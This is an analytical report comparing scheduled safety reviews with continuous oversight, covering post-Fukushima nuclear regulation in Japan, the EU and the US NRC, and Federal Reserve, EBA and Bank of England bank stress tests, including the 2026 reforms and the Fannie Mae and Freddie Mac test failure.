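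NISA's lack of power to order backfits mattered, but the law allowed operators to make them voluntarily. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami scenario, and the operator of the Tokai Daini plant decided to build a seven-metre wall to protect its emergency pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, above the operator's 2002 estimate of 4.9 metres. Protecting Fukushima Daiichi against a 15-metre flood would have been a much larger job, although temporary measures would have cost less. The National Diet's commission attributes TEPCO's reluctance to fear that new safety rules would interrupt the operation of its reactors and weaken its position in lawsuits.

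The 2008 calculation helps show how these explanations fit together. TEPCO had identified the danger, but no procedure required it to submit the finding or required NISA to decide what to do about it. The IAEA's standard procedure, in which the operator seeks the regulator's agreement on each shortfall, would have made it harder to leave the question open for years. It would have helped much less if NISA had accepted TEPCO's reasons for waiting.

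### Europe's stress tests

Two weeks after the accident, the leaders of the European Union's member states asked for a safety assessment of every nuclear power plant in the EU. These "stress tests" were an event-triggered review that covered only natural hazards, the loss of safety systems such as power and cooling, and the management of severe accidents. They share only their name with bank stress tests.

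The tests were meant to find cliff edges, where slightly worse conditions lead to a much worse outcome. At Fukushima Daiichi, a flood just below 10 metres would have left the ground around the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 dry, but a slightly higher one could have reached the generators and electrical equipment in the basements.

Operators assessed their own plants between June and October 2011, and national regulators reviewed the results by the end of the year. Teams from other countries then examined the regulators' 17 national reports. These teams had 80 reviewers from 24 countries, according to *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), by the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) and the European Commission. World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* puts the total at about 147 reactors, including some in Switzerland and Ukraine. The whole exercise took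 thirteen months, far less than France's fourth ten-yearly review.

The European Commission's *Communication on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) found generally high safety standards, but called for improvements at almost every plant. ENSREG's reviewers of these emergency assessments wanted common European guidance on natural hazards and urgent work to keep reactor containments intact during an accident. They also recommended a periodic safety review of each plant at least every ten years, including a new evaluation of natural hazards, according to the Commission text reproduced by EU Monitor. The EU's 2014 directive then made periodic safety reviews compulsory.

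Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that some operators had not reassessed the hazards at their sites with up-to-date methods. This omission was serious because an outdated flood estimate can make a plant's safety margin look larger than it is.

Another campaign group, WISE International, complained that the tests had no direct effect on the plants and that ENSREG had no say over extending the lives of old reactors. Operators and regulators had taken part voluntarily, and only a national regulator could order a plant to be modified or closed. Some regulators gave such orders, including France's ASN, which required a hardened safety core.

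### Japan's new rules

Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in September 2012. New safety requirements took effect in 2013, covering tsunamis, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and a total loss of power, among other dangers. Lawmakers gave the NRA the backfit power that NISA had lacked, so existing reactors must now meet new requirements.

The NRA has enforced the new rules on operating plants. In 2020 the two reactors at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to shut down because their operator missed the deadline for building backup facilities for use in a terrorist attack.

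The review timetable also changed. A system introduced in December 2013 requires operators to evaluate the safety of each reactor comprehensively and submit the results to the NRA, in principle within six months after each periodic inspection ends. At the time of the accident, periodic inspections took place at least every 13 months. According to the IAEA, operators must submit evidence that the reactor meets the regulations, an account of voluntary improvements, an analysis of safety margins and accident probabilities, and a plan for further work.

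Since June 2025, operators have also needed the NRA's approval for a plan to manage ageing before they can run a reactor beyond 30 years. They need a new approval at least every ten years after that.

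## The United States, which regulates reactors without a ten-yearly review

The United States does not require periodic safety reviews of its nuclear plants. Its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), relies mainly on supervision. It stations inspectors at every plant and deals with new hazards and standards one issue at a time. The NRC's *Periodic Safety Review*, a paper it wrote in 2010 for a visiting IAEA team, gives the fullest argument that this approach achieves the same result as periodic reviews.

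In 1977 the NRC began something closer to a PSR, the Systematic Evaluation Program, because older plants departed from newer standards in ways that might affect safety. By 1984 its staff had drawn 27 lessons from the programme and proposed a successor, which became a pilot scheme. The agency later moved many of the open issues into a programme that deals with each problem across the whole industry. In the early 1990s it considered a comprehensive review that would bring each plant closer to current standards, but decided against it, partly because it believed its resident inspectors and other programmes already gave the public adequate protection.

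### Licences and renewals

A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years. According to Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses* (2026), that limit came from economic and antitrust law, not a technical judgement about how long a reactor can run. The NRC can renew a licence for up to 20 years at a time. Twenty-five reactors at 13 plants are now licensed to run for 80 years, and 16 of them received that permission in the 18 months to June 2026.

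To renew a licence, the operator must show that it will manage the effects of ageing. The review concentrates on long-lived parts that don't move, such as the reactor vessel, cables and buried pipes, because routine inspections already cover pumps and valves. NRC staff assess the application, and an independent committee of technical experts reviews their work.

The staff's guidance on ageing changes with experience. It used to cover only power cables carrying between 2,000 and 35,000 volts. After the insulation of lower-voltage cables deteriorated in conditions they were not designed for, the staff extended the guidance to cables above 480 volts.

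Licence renewal is the closest American equivalent to a scheduled review of a whole plant, but it focuses mainly on ageing, which is narrower than the scope of a PSR. A review of ageing wouldn't necessarily reveal that a flood wall in perfect condition is too low by modern standards. However, applicants must also analyse possible improvements against severe accidents.

### Inspectors and the Reactor Oversight Process

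After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC held operators to stricter standards. Operators complained that its detailed demands distracted them from more important safety problems, and by the mid-1990s Congress was pressing for more objective criteria, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank. In response, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000.

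The process covers reactor safety, radiation safety and security, and draws on inspections and performance indicators. In 2010 each plant had two or three resident inspectors who monitored its operation full-time, and specialist teams visited from the NRC's regional offices. The agency put the total at 6,000 to 10,000 hours of inspection per plant each year. Operators report the performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, every quarter, and the NRC periodically checks them.

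When inspectors find a fault, the NRC initially estimates how important it is to safety. The operator can supply more information before the agency makes its final decision. Serious findings lead to extra inspections to check whether the operator has corrected the problem. Once a year the NRC sends each operator a letter assessing its performance and holds a public meeting or event about the results.

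The industry also inspects itself. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island, sends a team to each plant every two years. NRC staff read the team's reports to check that their own inspections are finding similar problems.

### How a new lesson reaches an old plant

The NRC can warn the whole industry quickly. On 28 March 2010 a reactor shut down automatically in an incident involving the power supply to circuit-breaker controls, and 17 days later the agency sent every operator a notice about it. The NRC can also send all operators a "generic letter" that asks them to answer questions or recommends particular precautions.

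Requiring a change to an existing plant is harder. Under the backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109), the NRC must normally show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that this increase justifies the cost. The test doesn't apply if the change is needed for adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant into compliance with rules that already apply. The NRC may also redefine what counts as adequate protection.

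Suppose an improvement would cost $12 million and prevent harm valued at $10 million. The NRC would struggle to justify requiring it under the cost test. Under the British test of reasonable practicability, an operator would probably have to make the improvement, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Under the backfit rule, the NRC also usually has to justify making an operator fix a shortfall, whereas in a PSR the operator has to justify leaving it alone. The NRC also holds that the law does not oblige it to keep raising the level of adequate protection.

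Fire protection shows how the process works. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama highlighted the danger that a single cause could disable several safety systems at once. The NRC concluded that its existing requirements were insufficient, but it took until 1981 to issue new ones, including a set for plants that had been operating before 1979. Later the NRC offered operators an alternative standard based on estimates of risk. The operator of the Harris plant in North Carolina decided to add pumps and an emergency diesel generator to adopt that standard.

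The NRC can act faster by issuing orders. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered security improvements at every plant and later wrote most of them into its general rules. In March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, it ordered operators to prepare for an extreme natural event that cut off a plant's power, for example by keeping portable pumps and generators ready. It also asked them to re-evaluate their earthquake and flood hazards with up-to-date methods.

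### Can continuous oversight replace a PSR?

The IAEA accepts alternatives to a periodic safety review. In the draft revision of its guide, it states that a programme dealing with issues as they arise can achieve the same outcomes if it has "appropriate scope, frequency, depth and rigour" and meets the objectives of a periodic safety review. The American system meets some of these objectives better than others.

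| What a PSR should establish | What the NRC relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant and its management can keep it safe until the next review | Inspections, performance indicators and ageing programmes | Inspectors examine only a sample |
| How far the plant meets current standards | New rules and orders, subject to the backfit rule | Nobody has to list every newer standard that the plant misses |
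| Which improvements the plant needs, and by when | Deadlines in each rule or order | No single plan brings the improvements together |
| Whether the licensing basis is still valid | Updates to the plant's safety analysis report every two years | An update need not reopen old assumptions |

In its 2010 paper, the NRC argued that its programmes covered all fourteen of the IAEA's safety factors, with no significant gaps. It agreed that regularly reviewing a plant as a whole was useful, but said that its assessments already did this every year rather than once a decade.

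The agency also compared its work with reviews abroad. It could not readily obtain the PSRs themselves, so its staff read four evaluations by foreign regulators and one summary by a utility. The staff listed 51 issues and concluded that all were in areas the NRC had already given similar attention. This is good evidence that the two approaches cover the same subjects, but weaker evidence that they lead to the same improvements, because the NRC did not report whether American plants had made each of the changes on the list.

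Some details in the paper do not fit its conclusion well. The NRC had required operators to look for weaknesses to external hazards such as earthquakes and floods, but only "on a one-time basis", in a programme that began with a letter in 1988. Inspectors still checked flood defences regularly, and the NRC identified no gap there. Less than two years after the paper, following the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked every operator to re-evaluate the hazards.

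A PSR might not have done better. Japan's ten-yearly reviews left these hazards out, and France also ordered major improvements only after the accident. But the IAEA's standard PSR includes hazard analysis, so an operator that followed it would have had to reassess the hazards without waiting for a disaster.

The IAEA's visiting team of 20 experts suggested that the NRC incorporate lessons from periodic safety reviews (Diercks, Chopra and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluation and Analysis of a Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports*). The NRC's own paper had similarly recommended that the agency study other regulators' findings more systematically.

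#### Small changes that add up

The main objection to reviewing one issue at a time is that small changes can add up. NRC rules let operators make many modifications without prior approval if each one causes no "more than minimal increase" in risk. The backfit rule creates a similar problem for improvements, since several small ones might each fall short of the substantial safety gain it requires but meet that requirement together.

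The NRC's best reply is that its inspectors check how plants have changed. As of 2010, a team visited each plant every three years to check the original design of selected components and later modifications to them. In 2009 these inspections took about 20,000 staff hours at 24 sites, or more than 800 per site. The inspections could uncover a faulty modification years before the next periodic safety review would have been due.

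The team could still miss an interaction between components it hadn't selected. An up-to-date probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates the likelihood of accidents across the plant, would help show the combined effect of many changes. Every American plant had a probabilistic safety assessment by 2010, but no general rule required operators to update it. Operators did have some reason to maintain their assessments, because the NRC expected any assessment that supported certain applications to meet a technical standard.

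Continuous oversight is therefore clearly better at finding faults that develop between scheduled reviews. It is less reliable at finding assumptions that have become outdated while the plant still complies with its licence. A ten-yearly review can find these if its scope includes them and the reviewers use good methods.

### The overhaul since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to overhaul its rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news*. The order also required the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks.

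The biggest change so far is a cut in inspections, which the NRC's commissioners approved on 25 March 2026. Together with changes from 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections, it reduces the standard number of inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of staff time but found little.

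The NRC eliminated five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moved their most important parts into others, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Since 2025 inspectors have aimed for the minimum number of samples under each procedure, rather than a number between the minimum and maximum. Every operating plant must still have at least two resident inspectors, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates*. In April the NRC approved a new approach to security inspections that needs about half the previous resources.

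These cuts weaken one of the NRC's arguments. In 2010 it cited the hours its staff spent on inspection and licensing as grounds for confidence that its system was as safe as one with PSRs. The cuts may do little harm if the lost hours were unproductive. But even an inspection that rarely finds anything may encourage operators to be careful, and the United States has no ten-yearly review to catch what inspectors miss. The commissioners also told staff to suspend a planned review of how well engineering inspections work. The NRC will instead review the new engineering programme 24 months after it starts.

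The NRC's first major change to reactor regulations under the order, finalised in October 2026, mainly helps applicants for new reactors, who can now use test data from government programmes (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). A September proposal would change how the agency sets new requirements for existing plants, the subject of the backfit rule (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

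A larger proposal, from July, would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a modification increases risk no more than minimally. Operators could also change some methods of analysis without the NRC's review if they had an acceptable programme for testing them. Better estimates might make cumulative changes easier to see, but the NRC would have fewer chances to check the calculations. In August the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December, after the executive order's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

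The July proposal would also double the maximum licence renewal from 20 years to 40, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains. The NRC points out that most American reactors have already run for more than 40 years and follow approved programmes for managing ageing. Inspectors would still check those programmes, but a reactor could run from its 40th year to its 80th after a single renewal review.

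## Annual stress tests of large banks

The United States supervises its largest banks continuously, as it does its reactors, but it also reviews the banks every year. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a severe recession, and normally uses the result to set how much capital the bank must hold. The regulator does most of the analysis itself, unlike in a periodic safety review.

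Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators measure it with the CET1 ratio, the bank's highest-quality capital (mainly shareholders' equity) as a percentage of its assets weighted by risk. The weights are 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

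Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of government bonds, $200 billion of mortgages and $300 billion of corporate loans. Its risk-weighted assets are $400 billion. If it has $48 billion of CET1 capital, its CET1 ratio is 12.0%.

### From a crisis exercise to a capital requirement

The first American test was a one-off response to the financial crisis. By late 2008 investors could not tell how much the large banks stood to lose on mortgages, and the banks often could not tell them. In 2009 the Treasury and the Fed tested 19 institutions against a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected. Michael Barr worked at the Treasury at the time and later joined the Fed's board. In his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he recalled that ten of the 19 needed more capital, $75 billion in total. Nine of them raised it from private sources within six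 months.

A regulator could start a run on a bank by announcing during a panic that the bank is short of capital. In 2009 the government could disclose shortfalls and offer to cover them, because Congress had set aside public money for banks that could not raise enough from investors. The Treasury had already put just under $190 billion into 18 of the 19 institutions. Barr thinks this backstop played a big part in the test's success. Bank shares recovered after the Fed published the results in May, but the government was also guaranteeing bank funding at the time, so the recovery can't be attributed to the test alone.

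Congress made the stress test an annual requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. From 2011 the Fed combined it with a wider review of how each bank planned its capital. The Fed could object to a plan on quantitative grounds if the bank would have too little capital after the hypothetical recession, or on qualitative grounds if the bank's method of working out its capital needs was unsound, even if it had enough capital for now. After an objection, the Fed could restrict the bank's dividends and share buybacks. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan on qualitative grounds, although the bank's projected capital was above the minimum.

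Banks complained that the qualitative judgement was subjective, that they could not predict the results, and that the test was separate from the ordinary capital rules. In 2020 the Fed responded by turning the test result into a number, the stress capital buffer, and adding it to each bank's capital requirement. It dropped the qualitative objection and left capital planning to ordinary supervision.

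Barr now regards that change as a mixed blessing. It made the consequences of a test more consistent, but it also narrowed what the Fed would consider when judging an individual bank, since a formula does not account for poor management.

### One yearly cycle

The Fed begins with a scenario, a hypothetical path for unemployment, house prices, share prices, interest rates and other variables. In the severe scenario, unemployment always reaches at least 10%. It must rise by at least six percentage points if it starts at 4%, but can rise by less if the economy is already weak. The Fed designs the test this way because borrowers look safest at the end of a boom, when banks may be taking the most risk.

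Banks with large trading businesses must also withstand a sudden shock to financial markets, and those with substantial trading or custody operations must also assume that their largest trading partner defaults (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The banks supply detailed data on their loans, other assets and income. The Fed puts the data and the scenario into its own models, which project each bank's losses, revenues and capital over nine quarters. For the market shock, however, the Fed specifies thousands of price changes and the banks calculate the losses with their own models. Banks also run the whole recession scenario through their own models, which helps supervisors judge how well the banks understand their risks.

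In June the Fed publishes the results for every bank, then sends each bank a preliminary buffer. The bank can change its planned dividends, and it has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider the calculation. The final buffer generally applies from 1 October, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2025 proposal, *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*. The Fed proposed moving this date to 1 January to give banks more time to comply.

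Most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets take the test only every two years. The Fed can recalculate a bank's buffer between tests if the bank's risks, finances or corporate structure change materially.

A bank that falls below its total capital requirement faces limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, but it doesn't have to close. The limits matter because many large American banks kept paying dividends during the 2007–2009 crisis as their losses grew.

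### Calculating the buffer

The stress capital buffer is the larger of two figures:

1. the fall in the CET1 ratio from its starting point to its lowest projected point, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets; and
2. 2.5%.

Suppose the Fed projects that the CET1 ratio of the bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets would fall from 12.0% to 9.1%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The bank plans to pay $2.4 billion in dividends over the next four quarters, which is 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is therefore 2.9% + 0.6% = 3.5%, or $14 billion.

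The buffer comes on top of a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5%, so the bank must hold 8.0% in normal times. If it started a recession with exactly that much, lost 2.9 percentage points and paid a year of dividends, it would still have 4.5% at its lowest point. The bank has 12.0%, which is four points above the requirement. Banks call this margin a management buffer.

The largest international banks must also meet a capital surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase with the minimum stress buffer of 2.5% and a surcharge of 4.5%, which bring its total capital requirement to 11.5%. DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company, has no surcharge, but its stress buffer of 11.5% brings its total to 16.0%.

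Fourteen of the 33 banks on the Fed's list have the 2.5% minimum, two of them only because their requirement is not yet based on a test. If a bank's projected fall in its capital ratio and its dividends together come to well under 2.5%, a somewhat worse result may not raise its requirement. A rise from 1.6% to 2.2%, for example, would indicate more risk, but the Fed would not require more capital.

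### Should banks know the test in advance?

The Fed has long published its scenarios and a description of its models, but it used to withhold many details of the models and did not consult the public on each year's scenario. In December 2024 bank trade associations sued, arguing that the Fed should publish its models and scenarios in draft and invite comments.

Banks argue that this would make the test more accurate. The Bank Policy Institute's *Stress Testing* (2024), a paper from a trade group for large banks, points out that the Fed's models generally predict much higher losses than the banks' own models for the same scenario. The group believes the banks' models are sound because banks also use them to run their businesses and examiners review them. But banks benefit from low estimates, and nobody can check the projections against actual results because the scenarios are hypothetical.

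The group's more specific criticisms are stronger. It says that the Fed's revenue models give too much weight to a bank's performance in the previous year, and that they project lower trading revenue when markets are volatile, although banks have usually earned more from trading at such times. An outside expert who could see the models might confirm or refute these claims, and the Fed could correct any errors.

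The second argument is about due process. The Bank Policy Institute argues that banks have a right to know the rule because the test result determines a legal requirement. It compares the test to a road where a secret algorithm sets the speed limit, so everyone drives slowly and some drivers still get fined. Similarly, a bank that can't predict its next buffer holds extra capital in case the requirement rises, which makes its loans more expensive.

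Daniel Tarullo, who guided the Fed's stress tests from 2009 to 2017, compares advance disclosure to giving students the exam questions. Suppose a model treats every borrower with a credit score of 700 or more as equally safe. A bank that knew this could lend mainly to people who scored just over 700. The model would predict low losses, but the bank's actual risk would hardly have fallen.

According to Barr, some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term financial contracts, known as macro hedges, that would pay out in a recession resembling the Fed's scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. The hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little real protection, because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive once a recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

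Banks adjusted to the test without seeing the full models, which shows that they will adjust if they can predict enough of it. This weakens the case for keeping the models secret. Supervisors who could consider more than the formula were an important safeguard.

Statistical evidence also suggests that much of the test was predictable despite its secrecy. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), by Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, examined four rounds of published results. Among banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in one year were almost perfectly correlated with those in the other. Losses under different scenarios in the 2014 test were also highly correlated, and the paper suggested that the Fed could learn more by using more diverse scenarios.

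These findings are compatible with the banks' complaint about volatile requirements. If one bank loses twice as much as another every year, their results are perfectly correlated even if both lose far more in some years than in others. The Fed's requirement also depends on projected revenue, which can change when loan losses don't.

Barr also worries that public comment on the models could steadily reduce capital requirements. Banks have much more reason to point out where a model overstates their losses than where it understates them, so successive corrections could mostly lower the loss estimates. Consultation also slows updates to the models. Barr sees a warning in how the earlier tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed growing risks.

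Both sides expect banks to hold smaller management buffers if requirements become more predictable. In its 2025 proposal, the Fed presented this as an advantage because banks could use the capital for lending. Barr considers it a danger because banks would be more likely to breach their requirements in a crisis.

The Bank Policy Institute replies that the ordinary capital rules are already public and that banks adjust to those too. It also thinks banks plan too far ahead to reorganise their lending around small quirks in a model. The first reply is a fair point about consistency, but the Fed uses stress tests partly to find risks that the ordinary rules miss. A test that banks can anticipate as easily as those rules will be worse at finding those risks.

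A bank can prepare for a stress test by buying a hedge or changing which loans it makes, and these may improve its result much more than its chances of surviving a recession. This problem hardly arises in a periodic safety review, where the operator and regulator agree on the standards before the review begins. An operator that prepares by installing another pump ends up with a safer plant.

### The 2026 test and the new rules

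The Fed tried out public consultation on the 2026 scenarios. It published drafts in October 2025 and final versions on 4 February 2026, which were substantially similar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). The main assumptions still changed from the previous year's test:

| Variable in the severe scenario | 2025 test | 2026 test |
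|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Lowest ten-year government bond yield | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks in its 2026 test would lose nearly $708 billion under the test's scenario. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recover to 12.7%. Every bank would stay above the regulatory minimums.

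The fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since the Fed introduced the stress capital buffer, compared with 2.8 in 2024. Projected loan losses had grown since 2025, because banks had lent more and parts of the scenario were harsher. But the Fed also projected more interest income, because banks had earned more during 2025 and interest rates fell less in the new scenario.

The 2026 results did not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Fed had voted in February to leave all buffers as they were until 2027, when it could use models that took public comments into account. As a result, eight banks that did not take part in 2025 still have buffers based on their 2024 results. After the 2026 test, large banks broke the 2019 record for money returned to shareholders.

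On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted six to one to adopt permanent changes to its stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's capital buffer on the average of two years' results.

Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever produces the larger loss, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* ("Fed passes stress test reform by six votes to one"), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The second shock makes it harder for a bank to prepare for only one set of market movements. Both sides of the secrecy dispute had shown interest in using several scenarios. Under Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2022, the Fed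 ran extra scenarios without linking them to capital requirements, and the Bank Policy Institute proposed combining the results of several.

Barr cast the only vote against the new rules, warning that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, argued that more transparency would assure the public that the tests properly reflected banks' risks. Bank trade groups welcomed the changes. The Fed expects them to halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements without materially changing total capital.

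A year earlier, Barr had set out an alternative that separated the test from the capital requirement. The Fed would set higher fixed requirements for banks with large trading businesses and use the stress test to guide supervision. It could then keep its models confidential and change them quickly, since the results would no longer set a binding rule.

That would largely answer the legal objection while preserving some surprise. However, as Barr acknowledged, the requirements would reflect each bank's own risks less closely. He would let the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases, but this would bring back some of the discretion that banks disliked before 2020. Tarullo, who had himself proposed basing a capital requirement on the test in 2016, also came to think that ending the link might be better. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better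 Markets, likewise wants to use the tests flexibly to find weaknesses and make banks correct them.

### What averaging changes

The final rule averages the two most recent annual results for banks tested in consecutive years. The averaging starts in 2028 so that both results come from models the public has had a chance to comment on.

Under the 2025 proposal's method, which the final rule closely follows, the Fed averages the projected falls in the CET1 ratio, adds the current year's planned dividends, and then applies the 2.5% floor. The Fed leaves dividends out of the average because each bank sets its own and can change them after seeing its result.

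If the fall for the invented bank was 1.9 points last year and 2.9 this year, the average is 2.4. With dividends of 0.6%, the buffer is 3.0% instead of 3.5%, and the bank needs $2 billion less capital. The table follows the bank for two more years with the same dividends.

| Year | Projected fall in CET1 ratio | Buffer using the latest test | Buffer using the two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 2.5% | – |
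| 2 | 2.9 points | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.9 points | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 1.3 points | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Averaging delays the full increase until year 3 and delays part of the year 4 reduction. The buffer also depends on whether the Fed averages before or after applying the floor. In year 4 the average fall is 2.1 points, so the buffer is 2.7%. If the Fed instead averaged the two finished buffers of 3.5% and 2.5%, the bank would have to hold 3.0%, because the floor would already have raised the second figure.

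The Fed had estimated that two-year averaging alone would reduce the volatility of buffers by about 17% for all tested banks and 44% for the largest international ones. A three-year average would have reduced it by about 40% overall, but the Fed rejected that option because the results would be too out of date. A bank that had sold a risky loan portfolio two years earlier might still have to hold capital against it, while one that had expanded quickly into risky lending would take longer to face a higher requirement.

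Averaging would currently make the requirements slightly stricter, because projected falls in capital have been shrinking and the older, worse results would still count. *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks*, a Risk.net analysis, compared the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026 and found that averaging would have increased the projected loss of capital for 16 of them.

The Levy Economics Institute warns that the effect of averaging will reverse when results get worse, so that requirements rise more slowly than risk. This is a serious objection, because a buffer is most useful if the bank builds it before a crisis. The Fed can still recalculate a buffer after a material change at a bank, but only if someone notices the change and decides it is important enough.

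The institute thinks the bigger problem is the scenario, which assumes that interest rates fall in a recession. The test includes the extra income that banks earn from high rates, but only part of the resulting fall in the value of their bonds. Averaging two results would not correct this, because both would have the same flaw.

### Two-yearly tests in Europe

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank regulation in the EU, and the Bank of England both run their main stress tests every two years. The Bank of England ran its test annually from 2014 but moved to the longer interval in 2025, partly to reduce the work for banks.

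| | Federal Reserve | European Banking Authority | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | One year, or two for some smaller banks | Two years | Two years |
| Who projects the losses | Mainly the regulator | The banks, under common rules, with supervisors challenging the results | The banks, with the regulator adjusting the results |
| Effect on capital | A formula sets each bank's buffer | Supervisors use the result when deciding how much extra capital to expect | Regulators use the result when setting buffers for individual banks and the whole system |

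In the EBA's 2025 test, the combined CET1 ratio of 64 banks fell by 3.7 percentage points to 12.1%. The Bank of England tested seven banks and building societies the same year, and their combined ratio fell from 14.5% to 11.0%. Both falls were about twice the 1.8-point fall in that year's American test. The tests used different scenarios, accounting rules and methods, so the results don't show that European banks were twice as risky.

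European banks use their own models, so the EBA has more reason to worry that they will choose optimistic assumptions than that they will discover how the regulator's models work. To limit the banks' choices, the EBA publishes a detailed method in advance. For example, banks must assume that their balance sheets keep the same size and composition, so a bank can't improve its result by promising to sell its worst loans halfway through the recession. Supervisors then compare the banks' projections and can demand changes.

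The EBA has set no pass mark since 2016. Supervisors use the results to decide how much capital they expect a bank to hold above its binding requirements, and a bank that falls below this level does not automatically face limits on dividends. Barr's proposal for the United States is closer to this approach than to the Fed's current formula. He cites the British system of individual requirements as a precedent for that part of his proposal.

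Like the Fed's averaging, a two-year interval between tests makes requirements more stable. Under the American rule, a new result will affect the buffer at the next annual update, but only at half weight. In Europe a new result can count in full, but a risk that develops just after one test may go untested for nearly two years. Supervisors can respond sooner, and the Bank of England can run smaller exercises between its main tests. In 2024 it used its own models to examine two recession scenarios without asking banks for new projections.

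## Stress tests and the failures of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Silicon Valley Bank

A scheduled stress test can fail to prevent a collapse in four ways. The regulator may keep using a model that no longer fits the market, the firm may not be due for a test yet, the scenario may leave out the risk that matters, or supervisors may find the problem but not make the firm fix it. The collapse of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 mainly illustrates the first weakness. The other three all appeared at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023.

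### The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders or guarantee investors against losses on them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. Congress created a regulator for them in 1992, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to develop the test and began using it in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two colleagues concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

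Every quarter, OFHEO checked whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of stress in the housing and bond markets. Its statistical model estimated how likely different groups of mortgages were to default, given the age of the loans, their size relative to the value of the homes, and the chance that borrowers owed more than their homes were worth. OFHEO ran the test once with interest rates rising sharply and once with them falling sharply, and based the capital requirement on the worse result. It then added 30% to the requirement to cover mismanagement and operational failures. The companies also had to meet a simple legal minimum for capital of 2.5% of the assets on their balance sheets plus 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed.

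The test never forced either company to raise capital. Both reported more capital than it required in all 24 quarters, and it often required less than the simple minimum. From 2003 to 2007 Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of its assets, while its legal minimum was between 3.0% and 4.5%. At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still showed both companies had substantially more capital than they needed. On 6 September the government judged them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

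### A model frozen by its own rule

Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the model from OFHEO's published equations in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) to find out what went wrong. They studied 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it.

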